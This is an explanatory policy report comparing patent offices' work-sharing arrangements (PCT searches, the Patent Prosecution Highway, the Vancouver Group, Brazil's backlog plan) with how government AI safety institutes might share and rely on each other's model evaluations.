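# Patent office work-sharing as a template for mutual reliance on AI safety evaluations

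## Why would patent offices be a model for AI safety institutes?

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. Patent offices decide who gets one. Inventors often want protection in several countries, so several offices examine the same invention. Since the 1970s, these offices have developed ways of using one another's results, known as work-sharing. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, reports that many offices use search and examination work from other offices to improve the quality of patents. In most of these arrangements, the office that borrows the work still makes its own decision.

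Governments have more recently set up public bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, to test advanced AI models. The United Kingdom announced one in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries with similar organisations. AI models cross borders as easily as inventions do, and people in dozens of countries can use the same one. An institute might be able to use another's test results as a patent office uses a foreign office's search, while still making its own judgement. Whether it can depends on what patent offices share with each other and how closely AI test results resemble that.

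### One invention in four offices

An engineer in Osaka who designs an irrigation valve and hopes to sell it in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe would need four separate patent decisions to protect it in all four markets. A patent applies only in the territory for which an office grants it, so a Japanese patent would not stop a factory in Ohio from copying her design. No office grants a worldwide patent. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets an inventor file a single international application, but national and regional authorities still decide whether to grant a patent. Europe counts as one decision because the European Patent Office examines applications for many European countries.

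Her application contains a description, which explains how the valve works, and a set of claims, which define what the patent would cover. The broadest claim might cover any valve, including a competitor's, that has a housing, a gel plug that swells in water and a spring that returns the plug. Examiners therefore judge the claims, and changing a few words can change the result.

She files first in Tokyo, on 1 March 2024. Under the Paris Convention, an older treaty on industrial property, she has a year to file in the other three offices and keep the Tokyo date as her priority date. Each office compares the invention with the prior art, which is everything made public before the application's effective date. If a German laboratory publishes a description of the same valve in July 2024, the article does not count against her in any of the four offices, provided that her Tokyo filing already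 disclosed what she claims. Prior art can come from any country and be in any language. The four examiners therefore search very nearly the same documents, with the same cut-off date.

In the search, the examiner looks through earlier patents, journals and other publications for documents that bear on the claims. Many offices list these documents in a search report and mark how relevant each one is. The US office combines the search with the next stage, examination, and issues no separate report. In examination, the examiner uses the documents to judge whether the invention meets the legal tests for a patent. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier document discloses everything in the claim. It lacks an inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness, if a person skilled in the field would have found it obvious from what was already public.

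Suppose the Tokyo examiner finds a 1998 patent for a gel valve with no spring. The engineer's claim is still new because it includes a spring. But the examiner also finds a plumbing manual that recommends return springs for similar valves, and objects that adding one to the gel valve was obvious. The engineer can argue the point, or she can narrow her claim to a particular arrangement of spring and gel that neither document suggests. The exchange continues until the office grants or refuses the patent, or she gives up.

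Offices generally publish an application about 18 months after the priority date, which for the valve means September 2025. Until then the file is confidential, and governments can keep some applications secret for longer if they involve weapons or other national security matters. After publication, anyone, including an examiner in another country, can read the application and commonly the search report and the correspondence with the examiner.

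By this time the American, Korean and European examiners each have the same description and much the same claims. Unless they look at the Japanese examiner's work, each of them has to find the 1998 patent and the plumbing manual again. Work-sharing is meant to reduce this duplication. Some of the repetition occurs because the offices apply different laws. The United States, for example, allows patents on a wider range of subject matter than Europe does, particularly in software, so two offices can read the same documents correctly and still reach different decisions. Searching for the same documents four times looks like the most wasteful part of the repetition.

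The Chinese, US, Japanese, Korean and European patent offices together received about 3.4 million applications and granted about 1.8 million patents in 2025, according to preliminary figures in *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (IP5 Offices, 2026). These totals count filings at each office separately, so an invention like the valve would appear in them four times.

### What a safety institute does

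TIME reported that the British and American governments announced the first institutes at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK, to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. Officials had felt that they lacked this capacity. The ministerial foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and said the speed of the technology's progress had come as a surprise.

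These bodies have since changed names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* linked to a focus on national security. The American one, originally the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The latest name fits a September 2026 executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). "Safety institute" remains a convenient general term for any government-backed body that tests advanced models.

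The core of the work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a user can make it do despite its safeguards. A recent example is DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with the US centre. It has 600 questions on chemistry topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), roughly 30 leading models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. The test also produced a finding about safeguards, since models answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has seen a test in its training data can score well without having the skill.

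A score of 67% means little without an account of how the testers obtained it. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. A weak attempt can make a capable model look harmless. The score also depends on which version of the model they tested. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American centre, notes that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine dangerous abilities thoroughly. A usable evaluation therefore needs a report as well as a score. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement among institutes in several countries that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin. Their reports should then describe the elicitation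 separately for each evaluation, state the uncertainty in the results, and explain the methods well enough for others, in principle, to repeat the work.

A patent examination ends in a legal decision to grant or refuse a right. Most safety institutes advise governments and developers but do not license models. The British institute cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing. It relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers and assessments of American and foreign systems, but it lists no power to approve a release. The European Commission differs because it also enforces binding rules on AI models under the EU's AI Act.

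### The international network

The institutes have had a common forum for about two years. Governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the US secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) says that Italy and Germany, which had signed the Seoul statement, were potential members at first, but that Kenya took the last place that September. The group launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although its patent office belongs to the group of five.

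In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the name reflected "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, placed the removal of "safety" in a run of similar changes. The founding mission statement gives their reading some support. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety", while the newer description refers to measuring and evaluating capabilities. The narrower purpose may matter less than it seems for reusing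 test results, since institutes can compare measurements only if they agree on how to make them. All ten members remained on the list when the Network met in Seoul in July 2026, and the guidance it completed then deals with this sort of agreement on method.

### Sharing, reliance and mutual recognition

One body can use another's work in several ways, some more binding than others. The least binding is sharing information. If the Tokyo office shares its search report on the valve with the Munich office, the European examiner is still free to ignore it.

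Reliance goes further, because it means giving another body's result weight in one's own decision while keeping the right to depart from it. The European examiner relies on the Japanese office's report if she starts from the 1998 patent, shortens her own search because she trusts the Japanese one, and then decides for herself whether the claim is patentable. She may still search again if something looks wrong. Many national offices treat searches made under the Patent Cooperation Treaty in a similar way, although the treaty does not require them to.

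Under mutual recognition, each side commits to accept the other's result as its own. Japan and South Korea would have mutual recognition of patents if each promised to treat a grant by the other's office as its own grant, with no second examination. WIPO describes a related arrangement that need not be reciprocal. Some offices accept an equivalent search and examination from another recognised office if the applicant submits sufficient evidence, such as the foreign report and the text of the granted patent.

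The same distinctions apply to AI. A British institute that sends its findings on a model to Canada has shared information. If the Canadian institute then drops a planned test because it finds the British one convincing, it has relied on the British work, and it can change its mind when new evidence arrives. Under mutual recognition, Canada would have promised in advance to accept the British result. A government may want to avoid repeating tests without committing itself to accept another country's results.

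### The apparent parallel

The institutes seem to share the patent offices' problem of duplicated work. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. According to NIST, the US centre completed an assessment of it, and in April the centre had evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The British AI Security Institute tested the same two models within months of the US centre. It wanted to measure how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities, and found that these two performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

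Few people can do AI safety evaluations. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which it must divide among cyber misuse, safeguards, the control of autonomous systems and several other fields. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French institute in the Network, that evaluators short of time, computing power, access and expertise should work out which decision a test is meant to inform and begin with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Patent offices are also short of skilled staff, and some of the smaller ones have no examiners of their own and rely heavily on international reports. A small institute that wants to know what GLM-5.2 can do might likewise start with the British and American results before spending its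 own staff time on the model.

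## How does one patent office use another's work?

An examiner can read a foreign file without any agreement between governments. Once the Tokyo file on the irrigation valve is public, an examiner in Seoul can open it online and use as much or as little of it as she likes. Other arrangements require more of the later office (the one that may reuse the work), and a few countries will grant a patent largely because a foreign office has already granted one.

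### Reading the foreign file

In WIPO's *Updated Responses to the Questionnaire on the Term "Quality of Patents"* (2017), 30 offices reported that their examiners take foreign search and examination results as a starting point. Examiners usually do this on their own initiative, and they get a list of documents and another examiner's reasoning about them. According to WIPO's *Work-Sharing Programs Among Patent Offices and Use of External Information* (2013), examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) begin a search report by running a routine that collects the prior art other offices have cited against the same invention.

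IP Australia's *Use of FERs (Earlier Search and Examination Reports)* tells examiners at Australia's patent office to judge case by case how far they can reasonably rely on a foreign report, and to adapt its reasoning to Australian law. For example, a US examiner may find an invention obvious in light of an earlier application that became public only after the new application's priority date, but Australian law doesn't allow this. If a foreign examiner objects that one document discloses everything in a claim, but the document turns out to lack a small detail, the Australian examiner can sometimes treat that detail as common knowledge in the field and object that the claim is obvious instead.

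Many countries also make applicants supply the foreign results. An applicant who claims priority from an earlier application must give the EPO a copy of any search the first office made. If she does not, the EPO requests it by a deadline and treats the application as withdrawn if she fails to reply. The engineer in Osaka would not have to do this, because by 2013 the EPO had exempted first filings from Japan and four other countries under a provision for offices that exchange search results directly. Either way, the European examiner receives the earlier search and may disagree with it.

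The Andean Community, a group of four South American countries, gives its patent offices more latitude. According to WIPO, an office can give the applicant up to three months to hand over foreign examination findings, grants, refusals and rulings that invalidated a foreign patent. It must refuse the patent if the applicant does not. The office can then choose whether to accept the foreign findings as sufficient proof that the invention is patentable.

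### One international search

The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) provides for a search before the national offices begin their own work. If the engineer had used the treaty, she would have filed one international application by 1 March 2025, and an International Searching Authority would have searched the prior art for every country she might later choose. These authorities are patent offices appointed by the treaty's members. WIPO's *PCT Newsletter* (2026) reports that 25 are operating, with appointments that run to the end of 2037, and that the members have also appointed Mexico's office. Applicants have some choice among them. Asia IP's *Additional international search options for PCT applicants in Australia* (2026) explains that Australians previously had to use their own office or Korea's, but since March 2026 can also choose the EPO or Singapore's office.

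The authority produces an international search report and a written opinion. In the report, the examiner marks each relevant document with a letter, such as X if it defeats a claim's novelty or inventive step by itself, or Y if it defeats the inventive step in combination with another document. The 1998 patent and the plumbing manual would each get a Y against the engineer's broadest claim. The written opinion gives the examiner's preliminary view on whether the claims are new, inventive and capable of industrial use. If the applicant files at the end of the priority year, both documents normally arrive about 16 months after the priority date. In most countries she has until 30 months after that date to decide whether to continue, so a discouraging opinion can save her the cost of several national applications.

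Each national office decides how much of the international report to use. In its 2013 survey, WIPO found that when the Ukrainian office had such a report, it searched further only for prior art that the international authority could not have found, such as applications filed in Ukraine. The Eurasian Patent Office, which examines for several former Soviet countries, added a search of its own database and of Russian patents and literature. Moldova's office found the reports very useful because it lacked access to various databases. To reduce its backlog, the British office made more use of negative reports when the international examiner had raised major objections and the applicant had not answered them. It also offered faster examination to applicants with positive reports.

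A better international search leaves a national examiner less to add. According to WIPO's newsletter, the authorities that run these searches now have 19 more national patent collections to search. Under amended rules, unwritten disclosures also count as relevant prior art.

Offices have also tried to share a search while it is under way. In a pilot that began in May 2010, an examiner at the EPO, the Korean office or the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) drafted the search report and written opinion, sent the drafts to colleagues at the other two offices, and considered their comments before finishing. USPTO's *Response to SCP Circular 8625* called the results of the first two pilots very positive, but the treaty's working group had concluded in 2013 that it was too early for a permanent scheme. From 2015, the USPTO tested two other designs. In the one with Japan, the second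 examiner extended the first one's search. In the one with South Korea, both examiners searched independently and the applicant received both results, so each search was a check on the other but no duplication was removed.

### The Patent Prosecution Highway

The Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH) starts only after an office has found something it is willing to patent. The US and Japanese offices began it in 2006, and offices have since replaced many of their two-country agreements with common rules. The Global PPH has 28 participating offices. The five largest offices launched a nearly identical scheme of their own as a pilot in 2014. It is still officially a pilot, and USPTO's *Continuation of the IP5 Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH) Pilot Program* (2026) extends it to 5 January 2029.

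USPTO's *Patent Prosecution Highway* (2025) explains that once an earlier office finds at least one claim allowable, meaning fit for a patent, the applicant can ask a later office for faster examination of the corresponding application. She sends a request form, the earlier office's last official letter before its decision to grant, the documents its examiner cited, and translations where necessary. A favourable written opinion under the PCT can replace a national office's letter. Every claim in her later application must correspond sufficiently to a claim that the earlier office found allowable, so she may have to rewrite some. She must make the request before the later office begins its examination. If the later office accepts the request, its examiner takes the application out of turn and examines it under national law.

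Suppose the engineer files her US application on 24 February 2025, just inside the priority year. An ordinary US application gets its first response from an examiner after about 22 months on average, so she could expect one in late December 2026. Meanwhile, she narrows her Japanese claim to a particular arrangement of spring and gel, and the examiner in Tokyo finds it allowable on 12 September 2025. On 6 October her American attorney rewrites the US claims to match and files the PPH request, for which the US office charges nothing.

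The office still has to approve the request, which can take months. The patent attorney Oppedahl (2016) published a list of real requests. He filed one on 25 August 2015, and the US office granted it 240 days later, on 21 April 2016. By the spring of 2016 the office was deciding some requests in as few as 19 days. If the engineer's request is approved promptly, she can expect a first response around late January 2026. Miller Johnson's *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026) reports that the average wait for these applications has risen from 7.5 months from filing to 11, because the US office now aims for half the ordinary wait in the same field of technology.

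The American examiner starts with the Japanese results and adds her own search. Say she finds a 2009 bulletin from an agricultural college that describes a very similar arrangement, and objects that the claim is obvious. The engineer can argue or narrow the claim again, perhaps by specifying where the spring sits. She cannot go back to claiming any valve with a gel plug and a spring, because that would be broader than what the Japanese office allowed. If the engineer narrows the claim in April and the examiner accepts it in June 2026, the engineer has her answer six months before an ordinary application would have received its first response.

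The American examiner could also have refused the patent altogether. Participating offices told WIPO that the later office shows "no deference to the search results or legal conclusions" of the earlier one. It promises only to examine the application sooner. The arrangement also passes on only favourable results. An applicant whose claims Tokyo rejected has no allowable claim to base a request on, although an American examiner may still find the rejection in the public file.

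The matching rule makes the earlier work easier to reuse because both examiners review nearly the same claims. But Arvonen (2023), in *Patent Prosecution Highway*, reports practitioners' complaints that the rule severely limits their chances to amend claims and hinders applicants who want a broader patent in the second country. Foley & Lardner's *USPTO Extends PPH Pilot Program to 2029* makes a similar complaint about the US restrictions. An applicant who expects the American office to allow broader claims than the Japanese one may do better to wait in the ordinary queue.

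The earlier office used to be defined as the one where the inventor filed first, so results were wasted whenever another office finished sooner. In 2011 eight offices relaxed the rule so that a favourable result from either office could support a request to the other. They called the change PPH MOTTAINAI, after a Japanese word that expresses regret at wasting something usable.

An office can also stop accepting a partner's results. From 11 March 2022, the US office refused Global PPH requests based on the work of Rospatent, the Russian patent office (USPTO, *Interactions with Russia's Intellectual Property Office*, 2022). If it had already granted a pending application faster treatment on that basis, it returned the application to the ordinary queue.

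### When reliance becomes the normal course

Nine Southeast Asian countries run the ASEAN Patent Examination Co-operation Programme (ASPEC), which began in June 2009 and makes demands on the second office similar to those of the PPH. The applicant applies by sending the second office a form, the first office's search and examination reports, and the claims those reports cover. The two applications must also share a priority claim. The second office may consider the reports but, in WIPO's account, is "not obliged to adopt any of the findings or conclusions" in them. Its examiner may gain most from material she could not have searched herself. For example, a Vietnamese examiner might easily miss a manual in Thai that a colleague in Bangkok would find.

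The patent offices of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom went further. They formed the Vancouver Group in 2008 because they were of similar size, had similar legal traditions and already worked closely together. In principles they discussed in Singapore in July 2009, they agreed that each office would, where possible, rely on a patent that another had granted or on its search and examination. They do this without waiting for the applicant to request it, and regardless of where the inventor first filed.

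In the Vancouver Group, an office that relies on a partner's work must say so in its own file and in its report to the applicant. If it decides to search or examine further, it must record why it thought the extra work was necessary. Where appropriate, it also sends feedback to the partner. The PPH and ASPEC also let an examiner repeat the whole search, but they don't require her to give a reason. Over time, each Vancouver Group office could learn from these recorded reasons where its partners find its work inadequate.

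It is harder to tell how much this changes an examiner's daily work. The Vancouver Group's *Technical Infrastructure for Improved International Collaboration on Search and Examination* (2019) restates the principle with little change. But the Australian manual, which covers foreign reports in general, still lets each examiner decide how much to rely on a report's reasoning. The words "where possible" make the principle compatible with that discretion, and an examiner who distrusts a British report could probably satisfy the rule with a short note in the file.

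### Granting on a foreign result

Some offices will grant a patent based on a foreign one. The USPTO has Accelerated Patent Grant agreements with Cambodia, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Mexico, Panama and Trinidad and Tobago. An applicant with a US patent can ask the patent office in any of these countries to grant her corresponding application on that basis. The office can still apply its own law, so it may refuse a type of invention that cannot be patented in its country.

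The EPO's validation agreements remove the need for a separate national application. The first took effect in 2015 with Morocco, which does not belong to the European Patent Convention, and agreements with Moldova, Tunisia and Cambodia followed. An applicant at the EPO asks for the patent to cover Morocco and pays a fee. If the EPO grants the patent, it has the same effect in Morocco as a national one, and Morocco does not examine again whether the invention is new and inventive. Moroccan law still governs the patent, and Moroccan courts can cancel it.

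These agreements come closest to mutual recognition in their effect, but only one side recognizes the other's patents. Cambodia may grant a patent because the United States has granted one, but the United States has not promised to do the same for Cambodian patents.

According to WIPO's *Sharing Search and Examination Work Products*, Sri Lanka's office accepts searches by any of the five largest offices for many foreign applications, and encourages applicants to submit claims that one of those offices has already approved. Other offices commission the work from abroad. The UK Intellectual Property Office searches 30 to 40 applications a year for Ireland. Turkey's office began preparing its own reports in some fields of technology in 2005, and had agreements with offices including the EPO, Rospatent and the Swedish office to prepare the rest. It planned to cover every field itself from 2016.

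A country with plenty of examiners can also come to defer less to other offices. Australia used to offer "modified examination", a shortened procedure for an application that matched a patent already granted in certain other countries. IP Australia's manual now lists the procedure under superseded legislation and practice.

### How the files travel

The later examiner must be able to find and read the earlier file. The Vancouver Group asked WIPO for a shared digital library of search and examination reports, and WIPO introduced the first version in 2011. Other offices can now join the system, called WIPO CASE (Centralized Access to Search and Examination). Providing offices make their documents available to the others, but an office can also join only to read them. The Eurasian Patent Office took part from 2016 but did not contribute its own reports until 15 January 2024, according to Patentica's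 *Expanding the role of the EAPO within the WIPO CASE system* (2024).

Global Dossier collects the five largest offices' files on applications that share a priority claim. Anyone can use it, and it provides machine translations of many Japanese, Korean and Chinese documents. The American examiner could therefore read the Tokyo office's objections to the valve in English without asking the engineer for anything. Such systems also reduce paperwork for applicants. CNIPA, the Chinese office, publishes rules for PPH requests to Canada under which applicants need not send copies of Chinese reports that the Canadian office can retrieve online.

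A list of documents does not show where the examiner looked. The USPTO therefore publishes its examiners' search histories, including the queries they typed, once an application is public. A later examiner can use them to improve her own search, particularly in a field she does not know well, and to judge whether the first search was good enough to rely on. If the Japanese examiner never searched agricultural journals, for instance, the American one can start there. The US office has long argued that the PCT's searching authorities should all publish their search strategies, because national offices would then trust the international reports more.

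None of these systems helps before publication, so a European examiner who started on the valve application in spring 2025 would find no public Japanese file. To close this gap, the EPO began a confidential exchange with the Austrian, Danish and British offices in March 2012. The national offices send it the prior art they cited, their search reports and opinions, and the technical categories they assigned to the invention. The EPO examiner considers these when examining the corresponding European application.

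Some countries had to change their laws before their offices could share unpublished results more widely. British law already let the UK office send such results to the EPO, and from 1 October 2014 it let the office send them to other patent offices too. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Patents Worksharing* (2014) lists the conditions. The two offices must first have a working agreement that requires the recipient to keep the material confidential for as long as it is confidential in Britain. The UK office must also have completed a search, because otherwise there is no work for the recipient to avoid repeating. It sends only material likely to reduce duplication, such as the search report, any opinions on the application, and the claims that give them context.

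The applicant must also have filed an equivalent application at the receiving office, so that office already has a description of the invention. The UK office promised to announce each arrangement in advance and say what it would share, with whom and from what date. Applicants could then take the exchange into account before filing.

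## How much is work-sharing used, and what does it save?

Work-sharing is worth copying only if it saves somebody work. Patent offices publish a good deal about how many applicants use the PPH and how quickly their applications proceed, but much less about how many examiner hours it saves.

### How often applicants use it

Applicants made 31,405 PPH requests worldwide in 2024, according to USPTO. The US office received about 8,600 of them, more than any other office, but these made up less than 2% of the applications filed there. The share was 4% in chemical and materials engineering and about 1% in biotechnology. Chinese applicants made 3,355 of the US requests, more than American and European applicants combined. Use has grown since the early years. Between 2006 and 2018, IPWatchdog (2019) counted about 55,000 requests at the US office, or about 0.8% of 6.8 million applications.

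Americans use the scheme more when they file abroad. USPTO's *Patent Prosecution Highway docketing update* reports almost 11,000 requests by US applicants to other offices in 2024. This figure seems to include all requests that relied on American results, including about 770 at the US office itself, where applicants can use a favourable US opinion on their international application to speed up their national one. The number that went abroad may be nearer 10,100.

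The Southeast Asian scheme, ASPEC, is much smaller. ASEAN IP had recorded 1,436 requests by July 2023, or about a hundred a year since the scheme began.

The Patent Cooperation Treaty operates on a larger scale. Applicants filed about 275,900 international applications in 2025, according to WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026). In 2024 they took international applications forward at national and regional offices 645,100 times, which accounted for 53.3% of all patent filings outside applicants' home countries. The search is part of the procedure, so nobody has to request that it be shared. When searching authorities had three months to finish a report, they met the deadline in 87.7% of cases in 2025.

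These figures count the international searches that national examiners could use, but don't measure how much examiners rely on them. The two systems also overlap, since 9,141 PPH requests in 2025 relied on work done under the treaty.

The five largest offices still want to keep the PPH, even though it is small. CNIPA's *IP5 PPH Pilot Program Extended* (2025) notes that they agreed to extend their pilot to January 2029 and left the requirements for applicants unchanged. Any rules that put applicants off will therefore remain.

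### Time saved and work saved

The US office compares PPH applications with all others. In the figures below, an office action is a letter in which the examiner gives a decision or raises objections.

| US applications, 2024 | PPH | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first office action | 7.7 months | 20.8 months |
| Average time to final outcome | 15.3 months | 30.1 months |
| Office actions per completed application | 2.2 | 2.4 |
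| Allowed at the first action | 32.6% | 14.2% |
| Allowed overall | 75.1% | 61.9% |

PPH applications reached a final outcome 14.8 months sooner on average than ordinary ones, and about 13 of those months were saved before the examiner's first letter. After that letter, a PPH application took 7.6 months and an ordinary one 9.3. Most of the time saved therefore comes from a better place in the queue. An office can move any application up the queue, but the others then wait slightly longer.

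The US office changed its queueing rule for this reason. The ordinary wait for a first action had grown from under 15 months in 2020 to over 22. By the end of August 2025, PPH applications were waiting about 7 months and others about 23, according to USPTO's *PPH Adjusted Docketing FAQs*. The office considered this gap disproportionate and wanted "greater fairness for applications already pending". The new target for PPH applications is half the ordinary wait, so their wait should fall if the ordinary one does.

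In 2022 the US and Japanese offices set a voluntary target of issuing a first action within three months of a completed PPH request. The Korean, Chinese and Austrian offices later joined them. Under the new rule, an American applicant who files her request early could wait much longer than three months.

Other offices also report large time savings, although part of the difference comes from when they start counting. JPO's *IP5 PPH metrics*, which covers 2024, counts the wait for PPH applications from when the office clears the request, and the wait for all applications together from when the paperwork is complete. Counted this way, the US office reached PPH applications in 1.5 months, compared with the 7.7 months in its own table. In Japan, the average wait for a first action was 2.4 months for PPH applications and 9.1 months for all applications, and final decisions came after 6.2 and 12.9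 months respectively. Both groups therefore spent about 3.8 months between the first action and the decision, so Japan's whole time saving seems to have come from a shorter wait for the first action.

None of these figures measures examiners' hours. The nearest substitute is the number of office actions, and in the United States PPH applications averaged 0.2 fewer. Across 8,600 PPH applications a year, that would save about 1,700 office actions, roughly the number examiners write for 700 ordinary applications. The US office had 776,995 applications awaiting examination in April 2026, down from 837,928 in January 2025 (USPTO, 2026), so a saving of this size would hardly affect the total. The estimate could be too low, because an examiner with a good foreign search may spend less time on each office action, or too high, because PPH applications may be easier to begin with. At the European and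 Chinese offices, the average number of office actions for PPH applications was within 0.1 of the average for all applications.

### Why the allowance rates mislead

The US office allowed 75.1% of PPH applications and 61.9% of the others. An application can enter the PPH only after another office has found at least one claim allowable, which would raise the allowance rate even if the foreign examiner's work had no effect on the US decision.

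Suppose inventors file the same 1,000 applications in Japan and the United States. Of these, 600 are sound and 400 are weak. Examiners in each country allow 90% of the sound applications and 20% of the weak ones, and the American examiners never look at the Japanese files.

| | Filed in both countries | Allowed in Tokyo | Also allowed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 600 | 540 | 486 |
| Weak | 400 | 80 | 16 |
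| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 502 |

The American examiners allow 620 of the 1,000 applications, or 62%. They allow 502 of the 620 applications that the Japanese examiners had already allowed, or 81%. The gap between these rates is wider than the gap in the real data. It arises because the Japanese examiners had already removed most of the weak applications, not because the American examiners reused their work.

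IPWatchdog gives other reasons to expect better results from PPH applications. Their owners thought the inventions valuable enough to protect abroad and could afford to do so, so they may also have been able to afford better lawyers. Many had narrowed their claims to match those the first office allowed, and narrower claims are easier to allow. The same problem affects ASPEC's allowance rate, which was 98.32% of the applications that second offices decided.

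A better test would compare similar applications that differ only in whether the examiner had a foreign search. Yamauchi (2013), in *On the Efficiency of Patent Examination Process for Economic Growth*, came close by using international applications first filed in Japan. When another office has done the international search for such an application, the EPO does a supplementary one. Its report sometimes came out before the Japanese examiner's decision and sometimes after. Yamauchi could not see whether an examiner had read the report, so he assumed that every examiner who could have read it did.

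Directly comparing applications with and without a timely European report would still have been unfair. Applicants push their most important inventions through quickly, so the Japanese decision on these is more likely to come before the European report, and they are also readier to appeal if these are refused. Yamauchi therefore used the time the EPO took to begin its search as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether the report arrived in time but should not otherwise affect the Japanese result. He estimated that having the report cut the rate of appeals against Japanese examiners' refusals from 11.1% to 5.9%, and the share of cases in which the two offices reached different results from 42% to 6%.

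This is much stronger evidence than the allowance rates and suggests that a foreign search can prevent some disputes. The fall in disagreement is so large that its exact size deserves some caution. The method also fails if the EPO is slowest in the fields where examiners disagree most, because delay would then be related to disagreement through the field as well as through the foreign search. Agreement between offices is also harmful if the second examiner is repeating the first one's mistake. Yamauchi did not measure working time, although fewer appeals should mean less work for the Japanese office.

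### Brazil's backlog

Brazil used foreign searches on a much larger share of its work. Its patent office, the National Institute of Industrial Property (INPI), took an average of 7.2 years from the request for examination to decide an application in 2018. By early 2019 it had about 160,000 applications waiting and 332 examiners. INPI's *Use of foreign search as a tool for the efficiency improvement* reports 55 decisions per examiner in 2017. At that rate, clearing the backlog would have taken almost nine years even with no new applications. The delay also lengthened patents, because Brazilian law then guaranteed at least ten years of protection from the date of grant. Of the applications INPI decided in 2018, 62% qualified for extra time.

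INPI began with a small trial in 2018. It sent 680 applicants a list of the documents that foreign offices had found and gave them 60 days to amend or defend their claims. INPI dismissed the 150 applications whose owners did not reply. Among those who replied, 88% changed their claims.

The full programme, the Backlog Combat Plan, started in August 2019 with a target of cutting the backlog by 80% in two years. It covered applications filed up to the end of 2016, of which INPI counted 149,912. If a foreign office had already searched for the same invention, the Brazilian examiner sent the applicant a standard letter listing the documents. Managing IP's *Brazil* explains that the letter contained no technical comments on them. The applicant had 90 days to respond. The examiner then assessed the reply, and the rules prohibited any further search. If no foreign office had searched for the invention,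 INPI did the search itself and sent a similar letter.

By December 2021, pending applications in this group had fallen by 76.8%, according to INPI's *Updated Information on International Worksharing and Collaborative Activities for Search and Examination* (2022). If INPI measured this from the original 149,912, about 35,000 remained. The office then extended the method to applications filed from 2017 on. INPI forecast an average decision time of 3.8 years for 2022, a little over half the 2018 figure.

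Foreign searches account for only part of the reduction. The 76.8% includes applications that INPI searched itself. The office was also running a telework scheme that required participating examiners to produce 30% more than their colleagues. Many applications left the queue because their owners had lost interest. In the programme's first months, INPI dismissed about 25% of applications for lack of a reply. If that rate continued, it removed some 37,000 applications, or nearly a third of the reduction. Removing abandoned applications is useful, but a letter asking applicants whether they still wanted a patent might have removed many of them.

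The examiners' associations opposed the plan and asked a federal court in Rio de Janeiro to suspend it, arguing that it was unlawful and changed the agreed terms for examiners' performance pay. They also filed an internal complaint against the director of patents, saying that the plan doubled examiners' workload and created uncertainty in the patent system. In September 2019 the judge refused to suspend the plan while the case continued, and INPI's internal affairs office dismissed the complaint. Industry groups, including pharmaceutical associations in Brazil and Japan, supported the plan.

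The ban on further searching is the part most open to criticism. An examiner who suspected that a foreign colleague had missed a Brazilian publication could not look for it. INPI pointed out in 2019 that nobody had asked it to cancel a patent from the earlier version of the scheme, but those patents were very new, and the earlier version had let examiners search again when they found something relevant to patentability.

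INPI's figures continued to improve, with its reported patent backlog falling from 15,134 in October 2022 to 1,052 in March 2025, according to *INPI Brazil huge effort in reducing the patent and trade mark backlog* (2025) from IP Helpdesk, a European Commission advice service. These totals probably leave out many newer applications. In March 2026, IP Helpdesk (2026) reported that an appeal court had ordered the office to produce a new plan for its pending applications and carry it out under court supervision.

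### Why few applicants ask

The US office charges no fee for a PPH request and granted about 96% of those filed in 2024, based on totals in USPTO's *CY 2024 PPH Statistics Data*. Most eligible applicants must therefore have reasons other than fees or the risk of refusal for not making a request. Many applicants are not eligible in time to make one.

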